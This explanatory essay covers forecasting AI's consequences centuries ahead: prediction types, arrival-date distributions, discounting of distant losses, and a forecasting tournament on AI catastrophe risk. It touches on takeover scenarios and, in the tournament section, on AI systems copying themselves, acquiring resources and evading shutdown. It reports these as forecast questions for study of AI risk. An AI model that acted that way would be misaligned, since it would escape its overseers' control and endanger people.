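# The consequences of artificial intelligence centuries ahead: what can be known now, and why an undated possibility still matters

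## What is being claimed about AI's effects centuries ahead

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines, mostly computer programs, that can do what people need intelligence to do. Writers on its long-run effects use the term "transformative AI" for AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People often make two claims together about the centuries after such a change. The first is that a possible outcome deserves attention even if nobody can say when it would come. The second is that nobody today can know most of what will happen centuries from now, largely because it depends on discoveries nobody has made. The claims seem to contradict each other, since there seems to be no reason to attend to something nobody can know anything about. Much of the confusion arises because "knowing the future" can mean several different things.

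### Four kinds of statement

Suppose someone says that machines will take over all paid work. The speaker could mean any of these:

- An undated statement: at some time or other, machines will do every job better and more cheaply than people.
- A dated statement: they will do so by 2100.
- A conditional statement: if somebody builds human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, mass unemployment will follow.
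- A content statement, which describes the outcome itself: who owns the machines in the year 2500, what people live on, how they spend their days.

The conditional example comes from the economist Robin Hanson and is cited in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). That paper sorts forecasts a little differently. It has one class for dated predictions, two for conditional ones (scenarios, and plans that someone might carry out) and a mixed class for general remarks about the field, including claims that AI is impossible. It counts as predictions only statements that events could prove false, which may be why the undated "at some time" has no class of its own. If 2100 passes and people still do some jobs better than machines, the dated forecast has failed but the undated one has not, because it can be refuted only by showing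 that what it predicts cannot happen.

A dated statement also needs a definition of the event, or no one can check it. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the forecast "AGI 2027" but gave no definition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asked how anyone could grade the forecast a year later.

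It is possible to know one of these things without knowing the others, as the history of computer chess shows. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Open Philanthropy's (2016) review of early forecasts. The IBM machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon was right that it would happen, but his date was about thirty years too early. Many researchers also misjudged what the achievement would amount to. They had hoped that chess would do for AI what the fruit fly did for genetics, but McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complained that the programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting enormous amounts of computation for understanding.

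The physicist Leo Szilard was in a similar position in 1939, when he warned the American government about nuclear weapons. He knew that a chain reaction was possible and roughly what a bomb would mean but, as *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out, he could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years. It is also possible to know when something will happen without knowing the outcome, as with the American presidential election of 2032.

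That discussion of Szilard belongs to the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's title is a conditional statement, and its authors decline to put a date on the condition. There is nothing inconsistent in that, though a conditional statement alone gives no forecast. To get one, a person has to add how likely the condition is:

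P(outcome) = P(condition) × P(outcome if the condition holds) + P(no condition) × P(outcome without it)

Someone who is 90% sure that cheap, copyable human-level AI would cause mass unemployment, and who gives a 20% chance that anyone builds it this century, has to put at least 18% on mass unemployment from that cause. Someone else may accept the 90% but have no idea how likely anyone is to build such AI this century. They still agree that it would very likely cause mass unemployment if built, and that may be the part that matters for deciding what to do.

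### An arrival date as a spread of chances

People who don't know when something will happen usually still find some dates more likely than others. A probability distribution over an event's arrival date (the year in which it happens) divides 100% of the probability among the possible years, with a share for "never" if the event might never happen. The numbers below are invented to show how such a distribution works.

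| Period | Chance that the event falls in it | Cumulative probability by its end | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2050 | 30% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 2051–2100 | 30% | 60% | 1.1% |
| 2101–2200 | 15% | 75% | 0.5% |
| 2201–3000 | 10% | 85% | 0.06% |
| Later, or never | 15% | – | – |

Cumulative probability is the chance that the event has happened at least once by a given year. It can only rise or stay level, and it need not reach 100%. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year, given that it has not happened before. At the end of 2050, 70% of the probability remains, and 30 percentage points of it fall between 2051 and 2100. If the event has not happened by the end of 2050, the chance that it happens by the end of 2100 is therefore 30/70, or about 43%. This is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of about 1.1% a year over those fifty years.

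In this example the hazard rate falls with time. Each century without the event is some evidence that it is very hard or impossible, so someone still waiting in 2200 has less reason to expect it the following year than someone waiting in 2050 did.

The median in this table, the year when the cumulative probability passes 50%, is about 2080. The median alone doesn't show the remaining 40% chance that the event happens after 2100 or never.

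The table can represent every kind of statement except those about content. A dated statement corresponds to the cumulative probability for its year, and an undated one to everything except the share for "never". A conditional statement needs a new table that assumes the condition holds, for example that governments ban the research. Even someone who filled in every cell correctly might have no idea what the event would be like for the people who lived through it.

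Forecasters were giving ranges early on. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed, with a condition attached, that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. A year later, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for about 15 years before machines could do much military thinking alone, but he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Neither passage gives the likelihood of different parts of the range, as a probability distribution would.

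### From Butler to McCarthy

The idea that machines will take over at some unspecified date is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler compared the lever with the machinery of the steamship *Great Eastern* and judged that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants. He predicted that machines would succeed man as master of the earth, and called the upshot "simply a question of time".

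Butler gave no date, but he did describe what he expected. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and machines would treat them well because they would need people to feed them, mend them and help produce their young. This assumes that machines can't reproduce without human help, and Butler admitted in the same letter that they might one day be able to. If they did, machines could still become people's masters, as he predicted, but they might not treat people well.

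It is also unclear how seriously Butler meant any of this. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. He returned to the idea in a chapter of his novel *Erewhon*, but in *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872* he told Charles Darwin that the chapter only showed how a little ingenuity could defend an absurd proposition. He therefore deserves credit more for stating the idea early than for making a forecast.

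H. G. Wells discussed whether anyone could know such things in a January 1902 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, which The Spectator (1902) called striking. The printed text, *The Discovery of the Future* (Wells, 1913), begins with the past. For most of history, people knew of the past only what they remembered and what others had told them or written down. Then geologists asked why stones and bones that had always been lying about were as they were, and worked out a past that no human had witnessed. Wells called this the inductive past. He proposed working out an inductive future in a similar way, by looking for causes at work now instead of fossils and reasoning forward from them.

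Wells did not expect to learn everything this way. He thought large numbers of people average out like sand tipped from a cart: nobody can say where a particular grain will land, but anyone can describe the heap. He acknowledged the obvious objection that a Napoleon, unlike a grain of sand, can persuade others. If exceptional people really turn the course of history, Wells granted, forecasters can offer only conditional prophecy about human affairs: if people do this, that will follow. But he thought forces count for far more than individuals, so a forecaster could get the final result right and still miss the "accidents and accelerations and delays". He could imagine a world state some centuries off, but past it, in his words, "We can see no detail", and he claimed no knowledge of what might come after man.

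The comparison with geology is limited because the future has left no traces to study. Reasoning from causes works only if all the relevant causes are known, including any that nobody has discovered yet. Wells, for example, listed among the reasonable certainties that the Sun would cool and leave the earth frozen and dead. In 1902 nobody knew that nuclear reactions power the Sun, and astronomers now expect it to grow hotter and scorch the earth long before it fades. Wells was wrong about how the Sun would make the earth unlivable, but the undated claim that it will one day do so still holds.

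A century later scientists were saying much the same about AI. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, the British cosmologist Martin Rees (2015) wrote that assessments differed over "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel", with the more cautious expecting the change to take centuries. In another essay he wrote that human-level AI might be decades or centuries away, but that either was an instant compared with the billions of years to come. Like Wells, he said little about what would follow, except that machine minds might reach insights as far beyond people as string theory is beyond a mouse.

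Rees somewhat overstated the agreement about direction. McCarthy noted that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held AI to be impossible, and John Searle thought the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine was incoherent. Both disputed the undated claim, so changing the timetable would not have answered their objections.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, was confident that people would reach human-level AI but not about when. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) answered "Sure" to the first question and "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." to the second. He was confident because scientists had solved many hard problems, and he saw nothing people could do that scientists could not make computers do. He thought the date probably depended on fundamental new ideas, and in 2007 he wrote that most AI researchers believed this and that the date was therefore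 unpredictable. The philosopher Karl Popper had already used a similar idea to argue against predicting history in general. McCarthy's conclusion is right if "unpredictable" means that nobody can name the year, but it doesn't follow that every date from 5 to 500 years away is equally likely, or that nothing can change the odds.

In the same slides, McCarthy was more definite in saying that more of the same, such as much faster computers or bigger neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections), would not be enough. That opinion has held up less well than his wide range for the date. The systems that have since led forecasters to expect earlier dates are very large neural networks running on much faster computers, although researchers have also changed their design in ways that nobody had thought of in 2004.

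### What is still centuries away

Licklider and McCarthy thought advanced AI might take centuries to arrive. Many forecasters in 2026 expect a much shorter wait. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in late 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the team behind the scenario *AI 2027* expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. These forecasts may be wrong, and some sceptics still expect a long wait. But if they are even roughly right, what lies centuries ahead is mostly the consequences of advanced AI's arrival.

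For someone who wants to know about the year 2500, the date when transformative AI arrives matters less than what follows. If it arrives in 2045, 2500 is 455 years later, and if it arrives in 2095, 2500 is 405 years later. An error of half a century would be enormous for anyone trying to prepare, but it shortens the aftermath by only about a ninth. It is more useful to ask whether a government or a set of values in place when the machines arrive would still be there four centuries later, and what minds more capable than any human would do in that time. The writer Vernor Vinge thought that no human could answer the second question in detail.

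## Why a possible outcome counts when its date is unknown

People often take precautions against events they cannot date. A homeowner doesn't know whether or when the house will burn down, but buys insurance because the loss would be so large. The same reasoning applies to the long-run effects of AI.

### Adding up the years

For an outcome that can happen only once, the expected importance is a sum over all the years in which it might arrive:

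expected importance = Σ p(t) × S(t) × D(t)

Here p(t) is the chance that the outcome arrives in year t, and S(t) is what is at stake if it does, in lives, money or whatever else the person calculating values. D(t) is the discount factor, the fraction of its full weight that a loss in year t gets today.

Suppose this person gives later losses full weight, so that D(t) is always 1, that the same amount S is at stake whenever the outcome arrives, and that the sum has no final year. The sum is then S multiplied by the chance that the outcome ever happens, which is the total of all the p(t), so the dates don't affect it. Moving a 30% chance from the 2040s to the 2700s would change the forecast timetable greatly but leave the outcome's expected importance the same.

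That total can be large even when the chance in any one year is small. If the hazard rate h stays constant, the chance that the outcome arrives within T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T

because (1 − h)^T is the chance of getting through T years in a row without it. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, this comes to about 9.5% in 100 years, 26% in 300 years and 63% in 1,000 years.

These figures assume a hazard that never changes. If it halves every century, the total chance never passes about 18%. Doubt about the hazard also lowers the total. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2% a year or zero. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance over 1,000 years is 43%, and it can never exceed 50%. So a small yearly chance does not by itself show that an outcome is inevitable.

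The date matters after all if people discount later losses, if they need time to prepare, or if something else may happen first.

### Discounting later losses

Economists usually give later losses less weight. At a constant discount rate r, the discount factor for a loss t years away is 1/(1 + r)^t. If the hazard is also constant, the sum simplifies to S × h/(h + r). With a hazard of 0.1% a year, this equals S without discounting, about 9% of S at a discount rate of 1%, and about 3% of S at a rate of 3%. At a 1% discount rate, an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year therefore still counts for about as much as a 9% chance of the same loss today.

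Nobody knows which rate will suit the distant future, since it depends on how productive investment will be by then. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, worked out what this ignorance implies. It is tempting to average the possible rates, but he showed that people should average the discount factors. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and that whichever is right stays right. A loss of $1 million then counts for these amounts today:

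| Years ahead | At 1% | At 3% | Average | Effective yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $370,000 | $52,000 | $211,000 | 1.6% |
| 300 | $50,500 | $141 | $25,300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | $48 | under 1 cent | $24 | 1.07% |

At 300 years, nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case, because compounding at 3% has reduced the amount in the other case to almost nothing. The effective rate is therefore about 1.2%, and over longer periods it keeps falling towards 1%, the lowest rate that might be right. Using the average rate of 2% would have valued the loss at about $2,600, roughly a tenth as much.

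The result holds only if the uncertainty lasts. If the rate jumped between 1% and 3% from year to year, the high and low years would offset each other and the effective rate would stay close to 2%. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper that measures the effect using two centuries of American interest rates, states the same condition. Weitzman also assumed that the investment is small compared with the world economy and that its payoff does not depend on how the world turns out. Preparing for transformative AI breaks the second assumption, since the arrival of such AI would change growth and interest rates. He thought his basic point would still hold without that assumption, though the mathematics would be more complicated.

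It was also unclear which average to take. Greaves's survey of the debate, *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017), describes how the economist Christian Gollier got the opposite result by asking what an investment would be worth at the future date. A dollar invested for 300 years grows to about $20 at 1% and about $7,100 at 3%. The average is about $3,560, which corresponds to a rate of about 2.8%, and this rate rises towards 3% over longer periods. Neither method is fundamental, because both average sums of money when they should average how much better or worse people's lives would be. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, though economists still disagree about why. Governments have acted on it, and the British Treasury's 2003 guidance, for example, set lower rates for more distant effects, down to 1% for the furthest.

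Even at Weitzman's lower rate, a loss 300 years away counts for only about a fortieth of a loss today. Whether that is acceptable depends on why anyone discounts at all. Economists split the rate into parts with an equation:

r = δ + ηg

In this equation, g is the yearly growth of consumption, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is the rate of pure time preference, a discount on welfare merely because it comes later. In his 2007 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern set η at 1, g at 1.3% and δ at 0.1%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used about 5%. A $1 million loss in 300 years counts for about $15,400 today at Stern's rate and 44 cents at Nordhaus's.

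Most of Stern's discount rate comes from growth. He expected later people to be richer, so a lost dollar would hurt them less. This is a sensible reason to discount lost dollars, but not deaths. And if the outcome leaves people poorer than they are now, growth is negative, and the growth term makes later losses count for more.

For deaths and other harms to welfare itself, the dispute is about δ. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher after whom the equation is named, thought δ should be zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments and blamed the practice on weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he wrote that at 5% a year one death next year outweighs more than a billion deaths in 400 years, though the compound-interest formula gives nearer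 300 million. He thought people who discount for time usually have some other reason in mind, such as that the harm is less likely or that its victims will be better off, and that they should discount for that reason directly. This matters in practice because these reasons do not grow stronger by a fixed percentage each year. Some predictions, such as that something will happen eventually, even become more likely to be true as the period grows longer.

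The economists' main reply is that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from people now alive. Under Ramsey's own rule, a family with an income of £500 a year would save about £300. According to Greaves, Kenneth Arrow calculated that under plausible-looking conditions a zero rate would require people to save over two thirds of their income, for the benefit of descendants who would probably be richer. Arrow pictured each generation as accepting a duty to treat all generations equally but refusing to sacrifice itself completely to that duty. Such people in effect discount the future, even though they don't believe later lives matter less.

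Parfit also answered the argument that future harms should be discounted because preventing them could require too much sacrifice. Suppose people could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, with the same sacrifice. A discount rate could still favor preventing the minor one. It is therefore better to limit sacrifice through a separate rule about how much people must give up. That rule affects how much anyone should spend on the distant effects of AI, but has little bearing on whether those effects matter.

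Another defence of a positive δ appeals to special ties. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, found broad agreement among moral philosophers that the rate should be zero, but suggested that they may have neglected reasons that depend on who is acting, such as a parent's reason to favour their own child. Parfit accepted that people may favour their children, and perhaps their grandchildren, but he thought the preference should level off, since it is hard to see why the sixteenth generation should count for less than the fifteenth. He also denied that the preference justifies inflicting grave harm. A government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but it may not move its nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners die from the fallout. Building machines today that later kill or enslave others is more like moving the nuclear tests than like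 ordinary spending.

### Being ready in time

Someone who gives later losses full weight still has a reason to care about dates, because preparation takes time. Suppose the outcome has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year and effective preparation takes 30 years. If people start now, the chance that the outcome arrives before they are ready is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%. If they start in 50 years, they will not be ready for 80 years, and the chance rises to about 33%.

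The difference of 19 percentage points is the chance that the outcome arrives between 30 and 80 years from now. Starting early helps only in that case, because both groups are too late if the outcome comes sooner and both are ready if it comes later. Someone confident that it is centuries away therefore gains almost nothing by starting now. People who say the date is unknown sometimes act as if they shared that confidence, but someone who has no idea when the outcome will come has to put some probability on those fifty years.

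With a constant hazard, waiting doesn't become safer over time either. If nothing has happened after 50 years, the people alive then face the same 14% chance if they start at once and the same 33% chance if they wait another 50 years. Any argument for waiting that relied only on these odds would apply equally to them and to later generations.

Nobody knows how long it would take to prepare for advanced AI. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives this uncertainty as a reason to start preparing even if smarter-than-human AI is a century or more away. The essay was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering. Researchers would have to work out how to give a machine ethical goals, and governments would have to reduce the danger of an arms race. If this work took 100 years instead of 30, starting now would leave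 a 39% chance of finishing too late.

People could put off preparing without much risk if they could count on a clear warning. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives reasons to doubt that they can. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. Forecasters with excellent records put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. These examples were chosen to show progress coming sooner than expected, whereas Herbert Simon predicted that computer chess would advance faster than it did. Since forecasts can be wrong in either direction, it is risky to count on 30 years' notice.

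### What may happen first

The house might be demolished before it can catch fire, and a nuclear war or a pandemic could likewise end civilization before AI brings about the outcome in question. If the AI outcome has a constant hazard h and the rival event has a constant hazard M, the chance that the AI outcome comes first is about h/(h + M). This is the discounting formula with M in place of the discount rate r. If both hazards are 0.1% a year, the total probability of the AI outcome never exceeds 50%, however long the period.

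Stern's δ of 0.1% was a number of this kind. He accepted the case for a zero rate of pure time preference and added 0.1% for the yearly chance that humanity dies out from causes other than climate change. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a small positive rate on similar grounds, against Parfit among others. Such a rate is consistent with Parfit's own principle, because it is a discount for probability. But anyone who has already allowed for such events in p(t) will count them twice if they also include them in D(t).

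Some rival events only delay the outcome. A war that set AI research back by a century would change the date but might leave the total chance about the same. A ban would lower the total chance, but only if it were permanent.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will find spending on its prevention less attractive. In their model, everyone faces a yearly risk of dying and humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction. A purely selfish person discounts the future for both risks, since either would end their enjoyment of it. Someone who cares about their descendants discounts less for their own death, because their children will carry on the family. But no family survives extinction, so even they discount for that risk. A higher perceived risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient, and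 they give less weight to the future that prevention would protect.

Whether a higher extinction risk weakens or strengthens the case for prevention depends partly on whether the risk ever ends. If the risk stays constant forever, the same proportional cut adds fewer years when the risk is higher. At 1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 100 more years, and cutting the risk by a tenth adds about 11. At 0.1% a year, it can expect about 1,000 years, and the same proportional cut adds about 111. The conclusion reverses if the danger from AI is concentrated in a few decades and followed by a safer period. Cutting a one-off risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of reaching that period by 2 percentage points, whereas cutting it from 2% to 1.8% raises the chance by only 0.2 points.

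### Why possibility alone is not enough

An obvious objection is that too many things are possible to prepare for them all, and some preparations would work against others. Machines might enslave humanity, make everyone rich, or lose interest in people and leave for another star.

The objection is right that possibility alone is not enough. Calling an outcome possible means only that its probability is above zero, but the formula requires a number, or at least a range. A very long horizon doesn't provide one, because it also raises the total chance of other events, such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions. The argument therefore requires some evidence that the outcome's total probability is more than negligible.

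There is evidence that advanced AI could arrive. Human brains show that physical objects can be intelligent, and an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible design. If researchers never work out how to design an intelligent machine, they might eventually scan a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. The essay concludes that, unless civilization collapses first, anyone who thinks superintelligence (AI vastly smarter than human experts at nearly everything) is very unlikely ever to exist must be confident that both routes will fail.

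Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that the design route will fail and 80% sure that the copying route will. If the two failures are independent, the sceptic is only 64% sure that both will happen, which leaves a 36% chance of success. They are probably not independent, since a worldwide ban or some unknown fact about minds could block both. If they would always fail together, 20% is left. Either way the chance is far from negligible. (The next section takes up what forecasters actually expect.)

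This evidence is only about whether such AI will arrive. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening once such AI exists, a sceptic who gives the AI a 20% chance of arriving should give the disaster a 2% chance overall. Each added detail lowers the probability further, so the argument works better for broad outcomes, such as people losing control of what happens to them, than for a detailed story about the year 2500.

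### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If importance is chance multiplied by stakes, large enough stakes can make up for even the smallest chance. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. The passer-by doesn't believe him, so the stranger keeps raising the reward until even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is honest makes the offer worth more than the wallet. If the passer-by simply multiplies chance by stakes, he has to hand the wallet over. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that he should, because a tiny chance of something good enough is always better than a modest certainty.

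In arguments about the far future, even a tiny probability can produce a large expected loss, because so many people might live then. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight expected deaths. If the calculation includes 10,000 trillion people who would otherwise have lived later, the expected loss is ten million lives. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers whether to count future lives when assessing the risk of destroying the planet. Counting them would lower the limit on acceptable risk, but it is controversial, partly because it is unclear who would suffer the loss if those people never exist.

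*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which the long-run extinction risk from AI seems almost negligible, yet a planner who wanted the best for everyone would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove it, especially if the planner is patient and the economy grows fast. In climate economics, *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* shows that expected harm can grow without limit if there is even a tiny chance that the right discount rate on welfare is close to zero. In a simplified example, a harm that recurs every year forever, discounted at 1% a year, counts as much today as 100 years of undiscounted harm. At 0.1% it counts as much as 1,000 years, and at 0.01% as much as 10,000. Unless the probabilities of these rates shrink fast enough as the rate approaches zero, the average harm grows without limit.

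One response is to limit how much any outcome can count. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for Posterity*, hold that not even human extinction merits infinite negative utility. With a finite limit, an outcome that is improbable enough can no longer dominate every choice, though a very high limit could still lead to some strange choices.

Another response is to ignore any chance below some threshold. Most people do this, but it goes wrong if they apply the threshold to short periods. A hazard of 0.1% a year is about three in a million per day, so someone who ignored every daily risk below one in 100,000 would never worry about it, even though it has a 63% chance of happening within a thousand years. A threshold makes more sense if people apply it to the total chance over the whole period they care about.

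The argument about AI can mostly avoid the problem of fanaticism because it doesn't have to rest on tiny probabilities. In an essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk put the chance that machines would surpass human intelligence this century above 15%, even on assumptions it called highly conservative. Someone who accepts a figure close to that, and a few percent chance of serious harm, is no more fanatical than someone who buys fire insurance.

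But the formula measures how much an outcome matters, not how much anyone can do about it, so tiny probabilities can still arise when someone decides whether to act. If an outcome has a 10% chance and a single donor can lower that by one part in a billion, the donor has to weigh a tiny chance of making a difference against enormous stakes. A large government doesn't have this problem, because it might lower the chance by a whole percentage point.

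### Leaving it to people who know more

The strongest practical case for waiting is that later people will be better placed to act. They will know what kind of AI they face, they will probably have better tools, and money saved for them will have grown. At 2% a year, a fund more than doubles in 50 years. Parfit allowed that over four centuries somebody might find a defence against escaped radiation, in which case a leak then would kill far fewer people than one now.

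The lead-time example shows how large this advantage has to be. People who start now have about an 86% chance of being ready in time, and people who start in 50 years have about a 67% chance. Waiting therefore gives better odds of averting the harm only if the later preparation is more than about 1.28 times as likely to work. If an effort that began today would succeed half the time, one that began in 50 years would have to succeed about 64% of the time. It could easily do so, since someone planning in 1976 would have known nothing about today's AI systems, and much of that work might have been useless. But the later effort would need a bigger advantage if the hazard were higher in the next few decades.

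Summers and Zeckhauser found that when people expect to learn more, greater uncertainty about the damage can raise or lower the best amount to do now. Doing less now can be right when early spending might go to the wrong problem, or when later generations could repair the harm. Early action is worth more when it preserves a choice that people would otherwise lose, especially if the harm could not be undone. People can also start now on whatever would take longest and leave the details to those who will know more.

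An outcome with no known date gives us reason to act now only if something useful can be done now. The Sun will almost certainly make the earth unlivable eventually, and everything on earth is at stake, so without discounting, the expected importance of that outcome is about as high as it could be. Yet nobody needs to start preparing, because the danger is around a billion years away and a delay of a few centuries would do no harm. With AI, some of the danger may arrive sooner than we could finish preparing for it. Even then, early work helps only if its effects last until the outcome arrives. A technical discovery might remain useful for centuries, whereas a treaty would last that long only if every later government kept it.

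## How forecasters spread their probability over the next thousand years

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. During eight weeks of debate, they made forecasts about the next thousand years. The Institute published the results in March 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

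The Institute called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics who, in an earlier tournament, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected this "concerned" group to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%.

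Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might settle part of the dispute. Most of these questions were due to be answered by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Few participants changed their minds. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, that leaves either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of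 them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

### Similar totals, very different dates

The groups were much closer on some other questions. These are their median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will people develop powerful AI by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 0.12% | 20% |
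| Will AI kill over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI cause at least one of several severe outcomes within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
| When will AI displace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The severe outcomes were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population because AI's goals conflicted with people's, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of conflicting goals, accidents or misuse.

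The concerned group's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 170 times the sceptics', but its probability of the severe outcomes over a thousand years is only a third higher. A sceptic can consistently give a low probability by 2100 and a much higher one over a thousand years, because a 30% chance spread evenly over a thousand years puts only about 2.3 percentage points before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics did spread their probability fairly evenly, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100.

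The question about displacement asked when, if ever, participants expected AI to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other animals in 2023. The sceptics' median answer was 405 years later than the other group's. Both groups were confident that people would develop powerful AI by 2100, so the typical sceptic expected humans to remain the main force for about 350 years after machines surpassed them at nearly all useful mental work. The Institute listed that gap as something it still had to explain.

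Part of the explanation may be that some sceptics thought AI would need strong physical as well as mental abilities to do severe harm. Some also expected a long tail of tasks to keep requiring people. More generally, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly once AI was much more capable than they were.

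The difference in dates matters more to someone who discounts later losses. Suppose the concerned group's 40% all fell in 2045 and the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years from 2023. Someone who gives later losses full weight would compare 40% with 30% and find the two forecasts almost equally alarming. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the 40% shrinks to about 32% and the 30% to about 3%, which makes the concerned group's forecast about ten times as important as the sceptics'.

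Even so, several sceptics thought their own numbers for this century were alarming. One regarded a 1% risk as high. Another saw no reason for policy to differ depending on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

The participants also looked for evidence that might narrow their disagreement sooner. The most useful question they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If so, the median sceptic would raise the chance of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. If not, the median concerned participant would lower it from 25% to about 22.8%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair, learning the answer would shrink a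 disagreement of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of the dispute is about things the participants don't expect to find out by 2030.

### How far to trust the thousand-year figures

With eleven people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest answer. If one or two sceptics had answered differently, their median of 2450 could have moved by decades or centuries. Individual sceptics' final forecasts of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and those in the concerned group ranged from 2.4% to 55%.

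The organisers chose participants for their opposing views about 2100, so a large disagreement about this century was inevitable. We can't infer from its size how far experts or forecasters in general disagree. The rough agreement over a thousand years is more interesting because the organisers did not select for it. But it is an agreement among 22 people, half of whom came from circles already worried about AI.

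Some of the narrowing also comes from the change in outcomes. The thousand-year question includes disasters that most people would survive, and even a world in which nobody dies but people are miserable. The question about 60% of humanity dying helps to separate the effect of wider outcomes from that of a longer period, because it widens the outcome but keeps the deadline of 2100. On that question the concerned group's figure was 32 times the sceptics', down from about 170 times for existential catastrophe. The rest of the narrowing must come from the longer period or the still wider set of outcomes, but we can't tell from these medians how much comes from each.

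Forecasters who give similar totals may also expect different outcomes. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears centuries of misery under badly run machines could both answer 40%, but they would want different precautions.

The participants knew that nobody alive today would be able to check a thousand-year forecast, and one sceptic called long-term forecasts "very unreliable". Researchers have tested forecasters mostly on questions that resolve within two years, so a superforecaster's record is weak evidence of skill at predicting so far ahead. The figures are best read as a record of what careful people believed after weeks of argument. They are still useful because they show that someone can think an AI catastrophe this century is very unlikely and also think a severe outcome is quite likely eventually.

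### Where date forecasts stand in 2026

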